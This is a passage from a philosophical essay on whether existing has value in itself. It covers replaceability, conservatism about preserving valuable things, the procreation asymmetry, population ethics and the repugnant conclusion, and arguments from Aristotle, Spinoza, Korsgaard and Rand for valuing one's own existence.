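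That principle may seem to imply that death can't be bad for Cara either. Nebel replies, in line with the deprivation account, that a longer life would have been better for her than a shorter one.

Nebel's view handles most of the awkward cases. Pleasure is good for people, but nothing is good for pleasure itself, so we can exchange one pleasant sensation for a better one. Lasting forever may not be good for a chalk drawing. Unseen wildernesses are harder, because the view protects them only if things can go well or badly for an ecosystem. Nebel is inclined to think they can, and that they can for sculptures and friendships too, but he doesn't insist on it. Readers who find this strange can still accept what he says about Cara.

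If Nebel is right, Cara isn't replaceable, but this doesn't support the idea that her existence is good apart from her welfare. The reason to preserve her depends on her continued life being good for her. Nebel's principle gives no reason to preserve Ana, whose future is worth −3, or someone whose future would be entirely neutral. So we can reject replacing Cara with Dan without believing that self-aware beings are good by default.

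### History, attachment and bias

In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass sets out another reply a utilitarian might give: Cohen's examples are misleading because the old things really are more valuable. Old buildings, college traditions and the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable for their own sake because of their history. If Cara's past adds 10 to her 50, keeping her is the better option.

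Sass doesn't think this explains everything. He suggests that the reason to preserve something can be stronger than the reason to create it. Suppose the reason to preserve an old cathedral has a weight of 98, the reason to build a similar one has a weight of 90, and the reason to build or keep a theme park has a weight of 95. A town with neither should build the theme park, but a town that already has the cathedral shouldn't replace it with a theme park. He attributes the difference to the respect we owe to a shared heritage and the virtue of staying connected to it.

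This applies better to cathedrals than to Cara. If she has lived quietly and influenced no one, she has little historical significance, yet killing her to make room for Dan seems no less wrong. Sass mentions that we have a stronger reason to preserve a child than to create a more perfect one, but he sets such cases aside because they may depend on love for a particular person.

Quigley (2024) gives attachment a central role in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*. We become attached to things by living with them, and losing them hurts. He models the resulting bias as a multiplier, so a reasonable conservative might treat familiar things as 1.2 times as valuable as they are. On this model, someone who knows Cara well values her future at 50 × 1.2 = 60 and would not exchange her for Dan.

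Quigley thinks Nebel's view has trouble explaining why we should restore what we have lost. If a slightly better college has already replaced the old All Souls, the new one presumably has status-value too, so it is unclear why we should bring back the old one. Attachment explains why we wish to, and why the wish fades over the years. It can even be a reason to prefer something that has never existed. If a woman has spent years designing her dream house, it seems better to build that house than a different, slightly better one.

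The conservative preference for keeping Cara may be status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what we have because we have it. If Dan had come first, conservatives would have protected him against a slightly better Cara. Quigley accepts that attachment needs a justification and finds one in Cohen's idea of accepting the given. A man who is always ready to leave his wife for someone slightly better is unlikely to be content. This is a good reason for Cara's husband to stop comparing her with other women, but it seems the wrong kind of reason not to kill her.

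The suspicion is weaker when we are deciding about people. Cara can lose something by dying, while an uncreated Dan can't lose anything by not existing, so they differ in more than who came first. To test whether existing things deserve protection apart from what they can lose, O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) compares two "mirrored histories". In one, a valuable thing has always existed until someone destroys it. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever, so it exists for equally long in both. Anyone who prefers the history without the destruction has some evidence for Cohen's view, although O'Brien argues that Cohen's own examples provide none. Quigley grants that some people may have this preference but doubts that it is strong enough to explain how much people care about keeping what they have.

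### How much the reason to preserve can outweigh

Cohen declined to say how strong his bias should be. Crooked Timber's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007) quotes him as saying that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about their proportions. Quigley considers a multiplier of 3 indefensibly extreme. Sass thinks a historic building should usually make way for a critical new hospital, but he offers no general test for closer cases.

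These limits are much too low for people. With a multiplier of 1.2, we could replace Cara with anyone whose future was worth more than 60. McMahan thinks that a reason based on an existing person's interest is much stronger than a reason to produce the same benefit by creating someone. If it is ten times as strong, the reason to keep Cara alive has a weight of 500, far more than Dan's 55. But ten new people with futures like Dan's would still outweigh her, with a total of 550.

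McMahan therefore adds a moral constraint against killing people who haven't made themselves liable to be killed. He doesn't think the constraint is absolute, so replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions, but he expects it never will be in practice. He thinks the constraint is weaker for newborn babies and for animals that aren't self-aware, and that some of them are replaceable.

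The constraint doesn't apply to the doctor's choice about the single dose, since she wouldn't be killing Cara. If the drug would enable ten couples to conceive, McMahan's weighting favours the ten new people with these figures. Anyone who thinks the doctor should still save Cara must either give her interests even more weight or deny that the new lives provide any reason to create them.

### An exact duplicate

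Suppose finally that a machine painlessly destroys Cara in her sleep and builds an exact duplicate in her bed, with the same character and apparent memories and a future worth 50. The duplicate wakes up believing she is Cara, and nobody ever finds out.

| View | Is there a reason to refuse the swap? |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | No, since the total stays the same |
| Singer's exemption for self-aware beings | Yes, if Cara wanted to go on living herself |
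| Existential conservatism | Yes, but afterwards there is a reason to keep the duplicate |
| Attitudinal conservatism | Yes, for people who value Cara |
| Object-affecting conservatism | Yes, because going on would have been good for Cara |
| Value from history | Yes, because the duplicate lacks Cara's past |
| Attachment through familiarity | Perhaps not, if nobody can tell |

These answers assume that the duplicate isn't Cara. If having her memories and character is enough for survival, Cara has moved to a new body and there is nothing to regret. McMahan would probably disagree, since he thinks the continued existence of the same brain also matters.

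Chappell's view doesn't fit neatly into the table. He observes that swapping your glass of water for an identical one makes no difference to you unless you wanted that glass in particular. He thinks we should care about people as particular individuals, so something is lost when Cara dies, even if the duplicate's life is worth just as much. The duplicate can finish Cara's projects, but Cara has still missed something, like the novelist whose friend finishes her book.

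The two women have different histories. Sass says that *Guernica* puts us in touch with Picasso's genius in a way that a reproduction doesn't. Similarly, the duplicate seems to remember sitting beside Cara's friend in hospital, but only Cara was actually there. Quigley doesn't discuss duplicates, but he explains attachment by familiarity, and the duplicate is as familiar to Cara's friends as Cara was. They feel no grief, so the harm he associates with severing an attachment seems to be missing. His account gives the least reason to preserve Cara in this case, while Nebel's gives as much reason as it would if she were about to die without a replacement.

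The result changes if the machine builds the duplicate without destroying Cara and we can save only one of them. The duplicate now exists, wants to live and has a future worth 50 to lose. Singer's and Nebel's reasons apply equally to both women, and only Cara's history, or her friends' attachment to her, could still be a reason to save her over the duplicate.

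## Whether there is a reason to create more self-aware beings

If the machine builds Cara's duplicate and leaves Cara unharmed, the world contains one more self-aware being. Anyone who thinks that each such being adds value by existing should think this makes the world better, and should think the same about an extra child, or an extra billion children, as long as nobody else loses anything. Yet many people think self-aware beings are worth preserving but doubt that creating more of them is worthwhile, and it isn't obvious that these views are consistent.

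### Adding up lives

Suppose again that existing adds 5 units to each life. A thousand people whose experiences are worth 95 have lives worth 100 each, or 100,000 together. Two hundred thousand people slightly unhappier than Ana, with experiences worth −4, have lives worth 1 each, or 200,000 together. If existence is a pro tanto good and we judge populations by their totals, the second population is twice as good as the first, even though everyone in it has more bad experiences than good ones, weighted by how good or bad they are.

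| Population | Experiences alone | Existence as a pro tanto good | Existence as a default good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives at +95 | 95,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 200,000 lives at +1 | 200,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 200,000 lives at 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 200,000 lives at −4 | −800,000 | 200,000 | −800,000 |

The first two rows illustrate what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to accept this, whether or not existence itself adds value. Lee points out that if life itself is good, the conclusion becomes "super-repugnant", because the larger population can then consist entirely of lives that contain more bad than good.

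Lee's version differs from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the Center for Reducing Suffering describes, because nobody in Lee's larger population has a life with more good than bad. In the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the population ranked as better combines terrible lives with a huge number of barely good ones, so most of its people still have lives with more good than bad. For example, a thousand lives at −100 and 300,000 at +1 have a total welfare of 200,000, which is more than the total for a thousand excellent lives. That ranking follows from adding up welfare, without any bonus for existing.

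The extra repugnance comes entirely from the bonus, since without it the two hundred thousand unhappy lives total −800,000. A defender might dismiss this result because every theory about the value of populations seems to have one that is hard to accept, but that reply doesn't address the repugnance the bonus adds.

On the default reading, unhappiness removes the bonus, so the last row is not a problem. The third row still is, because 20,001 minds that each watch a grey field all their lives would total 100,005, and so would be better than a thousand people with excellent lives.

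It also matters whether the bonus grows with the length of a life. If every life gets 5 units, however short, we could produce more value by creating many brief lives than a few long ones. The declining curve that Lee considered has a similar result. With the same figures as before, life itself adds 74 to one life of 73 years, but a total of 146 to 73 lives of one year each. A value meant to explain why we should keep people alive would then give us reason to create a rapid succession of short lives instead.

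One way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to subtract a fixed amount from the value of each life instead of adding one. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) discusses critical-level utilitarianism, on which an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above a fixed level. The bonus of 5 works like a critical level of −5. If the level is 10, a thousand lives at +95 count for 85,000, while two hundred thousand at +1 count for −1,800,000. But it is then also bad to add someone whose life is worth 6 to her, even if she is glad to be alive and nobody else is worse off.

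### The procreation asymmetry

We could deny that a new life makes the world better at all, instead of looking for a better way to add up lives. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would foreseeably not be worth living, but that the fact that someone's life would be worth living does not by itself give us a moral reason to create her.

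Ordinary practice seems to fit the second claim. The economist and philosopher John Broome observes that the people saved by safer roads will have descendants, whose total well-being will generally be far greater than that of the people saved. Counting the descendants' well-being would enormously change the value of road safety, yet we routinely ignore it. Broome argued against the asymmetry for almost fifteen years and admitted that he still found it appealing.

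Saving someone's life is good for her because she gets to live longer, so it is hard to explain why there isn't a similar reason to create someone. One might answer, as Nebel does in Dan's case, that existing can't be *better* for someone than never existing. But McMahan points out that a life can be good for someone without being better for her than the alternative, if the good things in it outweigh the bad. We still need to explain why that kind of benefit gives us no reason to create someone when the corresponding harm gives us a reason not to.

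Several theories try to explain why we have reason to avoid creating miserable people but no reason to create happy ones by limiting whose welfare counts. If only people alive now count, we have no reason to have a happy child, but we also have no reason to avoid having a miserable one. Parfit considered and rejected the idea that we should count everyone who ever actually lives, including those who exist because of our choices. On that view, a couple would do wrong by having a miserable child but would wrong nobody by remaining childless.

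Frick shows that this second idea fails when every option is bad. Suppose we must create either J, who will suffer for 25 years, or K, who will suffer for 50. Whichever one we create, the idea counts only that person's interests, so it implies that we should have created the other. But surely we ought to create J, who would suffer less.

Both ideas also fail when a woman can easily choose between having a moderately happy child and a different, very happy child. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to choose the second. Yet neither child exists now, and having the first would not be bad for anyone who ever lives.

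### Reasons that depend on someone's existing

Frick thinks these theories go wrong by asking *whose* welfare matters instead of *how* it matters. Utilitarians treat welfare as something to promote, so to them it makes no difference whether we raise it by helping someone or creating someone. In Frick's view, our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existence.

Frick compares having children to making promises. If you promise to meet a friend, you have a reason to be there, but it doesn't follow that you should make more promises so that you can keep them. Similarly, we should ensure that if we create someone, her life goes well. We can meet this standard by having a happy child or by having no child, and we fail only if we have a child whose life goes badly. Frick adds that if we are going to create one of two possible children, we have a reason to choose the one for whom we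 can better meet the standard.

If this is right, someone can think that Cara matters enormously without thinking that we should make more people like her. We have reasons to protect Cara and care how her life goes because she exists, and we have no such reasons for people who are never created. This view also avoids the repugnant conclusion, because adding two hundred thousand lives at +1 doesn't improve anything.

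That last advantage is smaller than it looks. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell argues that the same puzzle arises within a single life, when we compare a short, wonderful life with an immensely long one whose pleasures are barely noticeable. We can't say that extra good time is neutral here, because then it would make no difference to someone whether she died now or enjoyed many more years of bliss. So we need some way to trade quantity against quality in any case, and we might be able to apply it to populations too.

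Chappell also accuses Frick of conflating two distinctions. The first is between reasons to bring valuable things into existence and reasons that depend on their already existing. The second is between valuing people only as containers of welfare and valuing them as individuals. Frick objects that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers. But a utilitarian can value each person's welfare separately, as Chappell does, and still think we have a reason to create more people. The objection therefore doesn't support the asymmetry.

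Frick also argues that if we care about someone's happiness for her sake, we have no reason to regret that her happiness is missing from a world without her. Chappell replies that we could just as well argue that we have no reason to be glad that a miserable person's misery is missing from a world without her. Frick avoids this result by saying that her misery in a world where she would exist is a reason not to bring that world about. But by the same reasoning, a happy person's happiness in a world where she would exist could be a reason to bring that world about, and Frick has no obvious answer to this.

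Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but reach a similar verdict. They argue that it explains the asymmetry only by relying on a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect restates the first. The condition "if we create someone, her life goes well" treats having no child and having a happy child as equally satisfactory, which is exactly what the asymmetry's opponents deny.

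The comparison with promises is also open to doubt. Aaron (2022) argues that this and similar analogies fail to support the asymmetry. Chappell finds the comparison offensive because breaking a promise is bad but keeping one is merely neutral, and he thinks a person's happy existence is better than neutral. Frick can reply that he is comparing our reasons for creating people with our reasons for making promises, not people with promises. Even so, the comparison shows only that some reasons have this conditional form, not that our reasons to benefit people do.

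Frick's account shows that one can consistently value persons without wanting more of them, but it gives little reason to think one should. He says he isn't offering a knock-down argument against opponents, and he relies partly on the asymmetry's apparent plausibility, which is disputed. In a survey by Dean Spears, nearly three-quarters of participants said there was a reason to create someone just because her life would be happy. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid and that people can come to accept the asymmetry by misinterpreting their own intuitions.

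### The preciousness of having lived

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doesn't share the intuition at all. When he thinks of his friends, music, reeds in the snow and a curb where he used to sit after school, he finds it incredibly precious to have been alive. He imagines a man, Wilbur, with a machine that can show him a possible person's whole life and then create that person. Wilbur can either spend a few tedious hours creating Carlsmith or take a pleasant walk to a café. Carlsmith says he would thank Wilbur for giving up the walk as solemnly as he would thank someone who had saved his life.

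Carlsmith then takes Wilbur's place. The machine shows him Michael, who, if created, would fall in love, raise children, make mistakes and die grateful for what he has had. Since Carlsmith would want someone in his position to create him, he thinks he should be willing to do the same for Michael. He stresses that he would be doing this for Michael, not to put more goodness into the world.

Gratitude is good evidence that Wilbur gave Carlsmith something valuable, but weaker evidence that Wilbur was obliged to give it, since we are often most grateful for what nobody owed us. Carlsmith also doesn't claim that he would wrong Michael by going for a walk. But according to the asymmetry, there is no reason at all to create Michael for the sake of his happy life, and that is hard to maintain while looking at the life in such detail.

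The argument gives much less support to the idea that existence itself is worth promoting, because everything Carlsmith would thank Wilbur for is something in Carlsmith's life. If the machine had shown a mind watching a grey field for eighty years, it would have been fine for Wilbur to go for his walk instead of creating that mind. If it had shown eighty years of misery, he should have gone for the walk.

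### Whether the pains count against starting a life

David Benatar's argument against creating conscious beings rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it. On this view, the pain in a life makes it worse than never existing, and the pleasure in it can't make up for that. Since every life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious beings.

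Mogensen shows that Benatar's conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant the asymmetry. Suppose Csaba's life has two periods, worth 5 and −1. For Benatar, the −1 counts against Csaba's existence and the 5 doesn't count in its favor. Benatar then assumes that something bad combined with something neutral must be bad overall. But he also says that we should be indifferent between never existing and a life with two mildly pleasant periods, worth 1 each, and no pain. Csaba's life seems better than that one, because the much greater pleasure makes up for a little pain. If so, it can't be worse than never existing. Benatar could avoid this result only by denying that it is ever worth suffering a little now for much greater happiness later.

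Belshaw (2024), in *A Response to McMahan*, reaches a view close to Benatar's. Pain always gives us a reason to prevent it, he argues, but pleasure gives us a reason to provide it only when someone wants it. Since nobody wants anything before she exists, the pains in a future life count against starting it, and nothing in the life itself counts in favour. Belshaw allows that benefits to other people can justify having a child. Without such benefits, he thinks, anyone who says there is no reason to start a good life must also give up the common-sense view that starting one is permissible.

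He applies the same reasoning to animals and babies already born. Because they don't yet want a future, their future pleasures can't compensate for their future pains, so there is a reason against continuing their lives, apart from the interests of others. Persons are the only exception, because they can want to go on living. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject his premises.

McMahan once defended the asymmetry but now believes that there is a moral reason to benefit someone by causing her to exist. He imagines a woman who can have either a child with a poor sense of smell or a different child with a normal one, and who chooses the first for a trivial reason. Most people think she should have chosen the second. He argues that a good life has a bigger advantage over no life than over a slightly less good life. So if there is a reason to choose the better of two lives, there should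 be an even stronger reason to choose a good life over none. Belshaw reverses the argument, saying that since there is no reason to start a good life, there is no reason to choose the better of two lives either.

McMahan has the better starting point, because more people are confident about which of the two children to have than about whether to have a child at all, but his inference is less secure. If Frick is right, a reason to prefer one child to another applies only when we are going to have one of them, just as someone who is going to make a promise should choose one she can keep.

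Belshaw also argues that if there were a reason to create thousands of happy people on a distant planet, we should be prepared to make unwilling people pay for it, as we tax people to save lives. He finds this unacceptable. But we also wouldn't tax people to buy birthday presents for strangers, although there is some reason to give them. The example suggests that reasons to create people are much weaker than reasons to save them, which is compatible with McMahan's current view.

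Someone who keeps the asymmetry can also resist Belshaw's main argument. Future pleasures might give us no reason to start a life but still cancel the reason that future pains give us not to. Having a child who will be happy overall would then be permissible but not required, as most people believe. This adds another unexplained difference to the one Bykvist and Campbell complain about, but it is easier to accept than the claim that a stubbed toe counts against starting an otherwise wonderful life and nothing in that life can offset it.

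### Whether copies add as much as new kinds of life

Even if there is a reason to create more self-aware beings, the thousandth of a kind might add less than the first. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, imagines a society that plans to settle other solar systems by sending out ships full of frozen embryos. Each ship will start a colony of about a million people. The society can send more ships that all carry the same genetic set of embryos, or fewer ships whose embryos are all different. The identical colonies will develop in very similar ways. Livermore stipulates that they will contain more total well-being, that the greater safety of varied colonies doesn't make up for this, and that the colonists don't mind having near copies elsewhere.

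Suppose the choice is between 100 identical colonies and 60 that differ from one another. If each of the first million colonists on every ship adds a bonus of 5 units, the identical colonies get 500 million units and the varied ones get 300 million. Livermore still thinks there is some reason to choose the varied colonies, because the world would contain a greater variety of experiences.

To make this more precise, he suggests using the economist Martin Weitzman's measure of diversity. We start with one life, repeatedly add the life most similar to any already included, and sum the distances at each step. If any two ordinary people's lives are 1 unit apart, three people score 2. A fourth person adds 1, an exact copy adds nothing, and an octopus whose experience is 20 units from theirs adds 20. On this measure, Cara's duplicate adds no diversity if her life is the same as Cara's, but adds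 some as their lives diverge.

Variety matters more plausibly when we decide whom to create than whom to save. Livermore describes a medicine that could save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or an equal number of people from a large, uniform one. Diversity favours the small group, but he accepts that equal respect for everyone might forbid us to choose on that basis. If the medicine treated infertility instead, he thinks diversity might reasonably decide who gets it. This fits the distinction between preserving and promoting. The existence of someone like Cara doesn't weaken her claim to be saved, though it may weaken the case for creating another person like her.

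Livermore also uses diversity to explain part of our reaction to the repugnant conclusion. The philosopher David Heyd described a world "swarming" with people whose lives are barely worth living, and the word suggests that they are all alike. If we instead imagine a large population whose lives are hard but as varied as our own, preferring it seems less obviously repugnant. This doesn't help with the two hundred thousand lives at −4, though, because each contains more bad than good, however varied they are.

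The value of diversity also does not support the value of bare existence. Livermore's preferred version counts only the variety of positive experiences, because otherwise we might have a reason to make someone suffer in an unusual way. A mind that saw a colour nobody else had ever seen, but felt nothing about it, would add no diversity of this kind.

### The survival of humanity

These disagreements matter most for whether humanity should continue, since that depends on creating new people. On the total view, most of the loss if humanity died out would be the vast number of good lives that would never begin, and the deaths of everyone alive today would be only a small part. A bonus for existing makes the loss larger, and it would make survival good even if every future person's experiences were worth −4.

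The bonus could also count against humanity's survival. Mogensen notes that the number of land vertebrates has fallen by an average of 28% over forty years, and that human beings may be displacing many more wild animals than there are humans. Suppose that one human life with experiences worth 95 displaces a hundred animal lives with experiences worth 0.1 each. Counting experiences alone, the human life is better, by 95 to 10. If every conscious being gets a bonus of 5, the animcal lives are better, by 510 to 100. If only beings with a rich form of self-awareness get it, the human life is better again, by 100 to 10. So a defender of the bonus has to decide which kind of mind has this value before judging whether humanity's survival is good.

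People often think that the procreation asymmetry favours extinction. Nils Holtug argued that among the billions of future people a few would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, while the happiness of the rest would count for nothing. Like Benatar, he assumes that adding something neutral to something bad leaves it bad overall. Mogensen uses cases like these, in which the numbers give each person's lifetime welfare, to show that defenders of the asymmetry should reject that assumption:

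| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

B isn't worse than A, because it only adds a life worth living. C is better than B, because the same people exist, their total welfare is higher and they share it equally. So C can't be worse than A, even though Afryea has one unit less welfare in C and the only other change is the addition of Beom-seok, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can cancel out bad things. Many good lives might likewise cancel out the badness of a few miserable ones, so the asymmetry doesn't show that extinction would be better.

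Greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things. E isn't better than A, because it only adds a life worth living, but E is better than D. So D can't be better than A, even though Afryea gains a unit in D. Likewise, even if humanity's survival is good for some further reason, adding all those neutral lives might cancel out that good.

Frick thinks the asymmetry is compatible with caring about humanity's long-term survival. Like some others, he holds that humanity itself is worth conserving, much as Cohen thought existing valuable things are. Mogensen thinks this kind of conservatism supports survival less than its defenders claim. The view does at least explain how someone could want future people to exist without wanting as many as possible. Each of us will die, so humanity can last only if we create new people, but a modest number in each generation would be enough.

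## Reasons for valuing oneself

Joe Carlsmith would thank Wilbur for creating him because of what his life has contained. Other philosophers have looked for a reason to value one's own existence that would hold for any self-aware being, whatever its life contained. If such a reason exists, a being that thinks it is worth preserving is making a claim that may be true, not just expressing a wish.

### Perceiving that one is alive

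Aristotle gives an ancient version of this idea in Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he asks whether a happy person, who already has every other good, also needs friends. To show that the happy person does, he first explains why such a person finds his own existence desirable. He argues that human life, in the full sense, is the activity of perceiving and thinking, and that life is good and pleasant in itself. Anyone who sees or walks also perceives that he is doing so, and to perceive that one is perceiving or thinking is to perceive that one exists. Since it is pleasant to perceive something good in oneself, it is pleasant to be aware that one is alive.

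On this account, self-awareness lets a being enjoy a good it already has, rather than making its life good. The argument therefore depends on the premise that life is good, for which Aristotle gives two reasons. The first is that everyone desires life, but this shows only that people value it. The second is that life is determinate, meaning that it has a definite form, and that whatever is determinate has the nature of the good. Aristotle makes an exception for a life of pain because it is "formless", in Peters's 1893 translation. It is hard to see why pain would be formless, since a migraine can have a definite start, location and end.

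Aristotle makes the same exception for corrupt lives. He doesn't say whether pain and corruption remove the goodness of life or merely outweigh it. Machek (2023), in *Aristotle on the Natural Goodness of Life*, takes him to allow that every human life has some value apart from its usefulness, because human lives are among nature's ends, but not enough to make a life worth living. This fits the pro tanto reading, on which Bo's existence still adds its 5 units even though his suffering takes away 20. (Machek must be setting the standard for a life worth living above zero, since otherwise a neutral life with any natural goodness would meet it.)

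When Aristotle sums up his argument, he gives a narrower reason, that a good person's existence is desirable because he perceives his own goodness. This may give a brave and generous person reason to value himself, but it gives less reason to someone with ordinary faults. It also concerns a person's character more than the fact that he is alive.

### Striving to stay in existence

In his *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza tries to explain human beings by the same laws as the rest of nature, without assuming that nature has purposes. He holds that each thing, as far as it depends on its own nature, "strives to persevere in its being". According to Viljanen's *On the Derivation and Meaning of Spinoza's Conatus Doctrine*, Spinoza regards this striving as the innermost essence of everything, including human beings. In Part 4 of the *Ethics*, he infers that nobody wishes to preserve his being for the sake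 of anything else.

Spinoza thinks we judge things to be good because we strive for them, not the other way round. For him, asking why striving for something should make it good gets the order backwards. His view fits the aim of showing that concepts such as good and evil have a basis in human psychology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* describes.

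Spinoza's answer explains why a being calls its own existence good, but it doesn't show that the being is right. A smoker strives to get his next cigarette and can still sensibly ask whether it is worth having. Spinoza could reply that the craving comes from outside influences, while the striving to exist comes from the smoker's own nature. But the origin of that striving doesn't show that existence is good. Also, everything strives to exist, so a tapeworm's existence is good from its standpoint just as my existence is good from mine, and neither fact gives anyone else a reason to preserve us.

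It is also not obvious that people want to exist only for the sake of existing. A man with a failing heart may want to live until his daughter's wedding and be ready to die afterwards. Spinoza derives his claim that nobody is like this from his definition of striving, not from observing how people think about their own deaths.

### The regress argument

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) returns to an argument she first attributed to Kant in 1986. If the argument works, any being that chooses anything for a reason has to value itself.

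Suppose Priya decides to learn the cello. She thinks that playing is worth the hours of practice. The mere fact that she wants to play can't be what makes it worthwhile, because she also wants to keep looking at her phone and doesn't think that is worth much. If playing the cello isn't good in itself either, something else must make it good. Korsgaard's answer is that Priya makes it good by rationally choosing it. Because we trace the value of her ends back to its source, philosophers call this the regress argument. Up to step 5, the following version is based on the reconstruction by Ridge (2005), in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*:

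1. When we choose something rationally, we rightly judge it to be good.
2. It is good only because we rationally choose it.
3. So rational nature is the condition of the goodness of everything else, and doesn't depend on any further condition.
4. Whatever is the unconditioned condition of all other goodness must itself be unconditionally good.
5. So rational nature is unconditionally good, and each of us must value it in ourselves.
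6. Other rational beings have the same nature, so we must value it in them too.

The usual defence of step 2 is that the alternative is mysterious. If things were good before anyone chose them, there would have to be irreducible facts about goodness, and it is hard to see how we could know them. Ridge replies that this overlooks quasi-realism, the view that moral judgements mainly express attitudes but that we can still talk as if they described facts. A quasi-realist can say that some things are good whether or not anyone chooses them, because saying so also expresses an attitude. For example, Allan Gibbard says the norms we accept forbid starving oneself for a trim figure, whatever the starving person prefers.

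One of Korsgaard's examples is also a problem for step 2. Her mountain climber can tell us about the wider views, the struggle with the elements and the fears she overcomes, and doesn't think her desire alone gives the climb its value. Ridge points out that this makes it sound as if the climber chooses the climb because it is already good.

Steps 2 and 5 are also in tension. If things are good only because rational beings choose or value them, then rational nature should also be good only because they choose or value it. Ridge compares this to the argument that everything must have a cause, so there must be a first cause that has none. Korsgaard later accepted that we confer value even on ourselves. All rational beings could still have this value if none of them could fail to value themselves. But people who lose their self-respect do seem to fail to value themselves, and Ridge notes that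 Kantians have explained especially well why self-respect is important.

Kant may not have offered the regress argument. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, reads the passage that Korsgaard relies on as a survey of candidates for an end that is valid for everyone, not as a regress. He also denies that Kant thought we are special because we confer value on what we choose. If Timmermann is right, Kant's own reasons for thinking that persons have dignity might be sound even if the regress argument isn't.

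### Whether a source of value must be valuable

Many things lack the qualities they give to others, which counts against step 4, even though the step sounds natural. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan, 2025) quotes the philosopher Rae Langton, who points out that we don't expect people who paint things blue to be blue, and that chicken manure can produce good roses. Langton compares step 4 to the gods congratulating themselves on being good because their love makes other things good.

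A defender can reply that manure is only a cause of roses, which would be just as good if they had grown some other way, whereas choice is supposed to *make* its objects good, not just cause them to exist. Ridge has a better comparison. Even if things are good only when someone has an inclination towards them, it doesn't follow that inclinations are good. Some of the Stoics seem to have held a view like this while thinking that inclinations are bad, and Kant himself wrote that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of them. Ridge also draws on Moore's view that a part may be essential to the value of a whole without having any value itself.

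Andrea Sangiovanni, another critic Erkan discusses, thinks the argument confuses what valuing is with what makes things valuable. Valuing something may mean endorsing it after reflection. But if asked why playing the cello is worthwhile, Priya would talk about the music, not about her capacity to endorse things. So she can value playing the cello without assuming that this capacity is valuable.

The novelist Ayn Rand made a similar inference about life. Moen (2012) explains in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* that Rand defined a value as something one acts to gain or keep. When a cat chases a mouse, catching the mouse is a value for the cat and escaping is a value for the mouse. Rocks and rivers pursue nothing, so they have no values. Rand also imagined an indestructible robot that moves and acts but can't be affected by anything. She thought it could have no values because it would have nothing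 to lose. Since life makes values possible, she concluded that life is the ultimate value, the only thing worth having for its own sake.

Moen agrees that only living agents have values and that they must pursue values to stay alive. But this shows only that values depend on life. Rand herself added that her ethics applies to someone only once she has chosen to live, so we still need to know why anyone should make that choice. Moen considers four attempts to solve this problem:

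- Douglas Rasmussen thinks that life is valuable because of what it is, whether or not we choose it. Moen answers that even if our bodies naturally aim at survival, it doesn't follow that we ought to.
- Nathaniel Branden argued that anyone who acts without treating life as the standard of value contradicts himself, since he could not act at all unless he were alive. Moen answers that a hedonist can value life passionately, as a condition of pleasure, without making it his ultimate value.
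- Irfan Khawaja compares the choice to live with the principle of non-contradiction, which even its opponents must use when they argue against it. Moen answers that people can reject life as their ultimate value and still live and reason.
- Allan Gotthelf thinks that the choice is neither necessary nor optional, because there is no earlier standard by which to judge it. Moen answers that people clearly do have other options, as utilitarians and Kantians demonstrate.

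Branden's argument is the closest to Korsgaard's, and Moen's reply to Branden applies to both. If we need X to do something, we have a reason to want X as long as we want to do that thing, but we don't yet have a reason to value X for its own sake. This is also why Raz could call life a precondition of good things without calling it good in itself.

Moen thinks it is rational to choose to live if and only if one can expect more happiness than unhappiness. To support this, he changes Rand's example. He thinks a robot that could be destroyed but felt nothing would have no reason to avoid destruction, because nothing would matter to it, while an indestructible robot with human emotions would have a reason not to burn down its own house. Moen also imagines a patient who can pay $5 for an anaesthetic before an operation. Without it, she will be in excruciating pain, but the operation will go just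 as well and cause no psychological harm afterwards. She should obviously pay, even though the anaesthetic won't affect her survival.

In another of Moen's cases, a prisoner must choose between a lethal injection that kills in ten minutes and a crucifixion that kills in two days. Everyone would advise the injection, even though the crucifixion would let the prisoner live longer. These examples refute the idea that survival is all that matters, but they are weaker evidence that life has no value of its own. Even if the extra time alive had a little value, the suffering of crucifixion could outweigh it. The unfeeling robot is Moen's most useful case here, though a being like Mogensen's Artemis, who can think about what she has reason to do, might care about her survival even without feelings.

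Moen adds that Rand's view may have been closer to his than it appears. She said that happiness is the purpose of ethics and life is its standard. On this reading, we should aim at life because doing so is the best way to become happy. Whether it is the best way depends on human psychology. If it is, a person has a good reason to treat her life as her highest value, but because this makes her happier, not because existing is good in itself.

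### Korsgaard's revised argument

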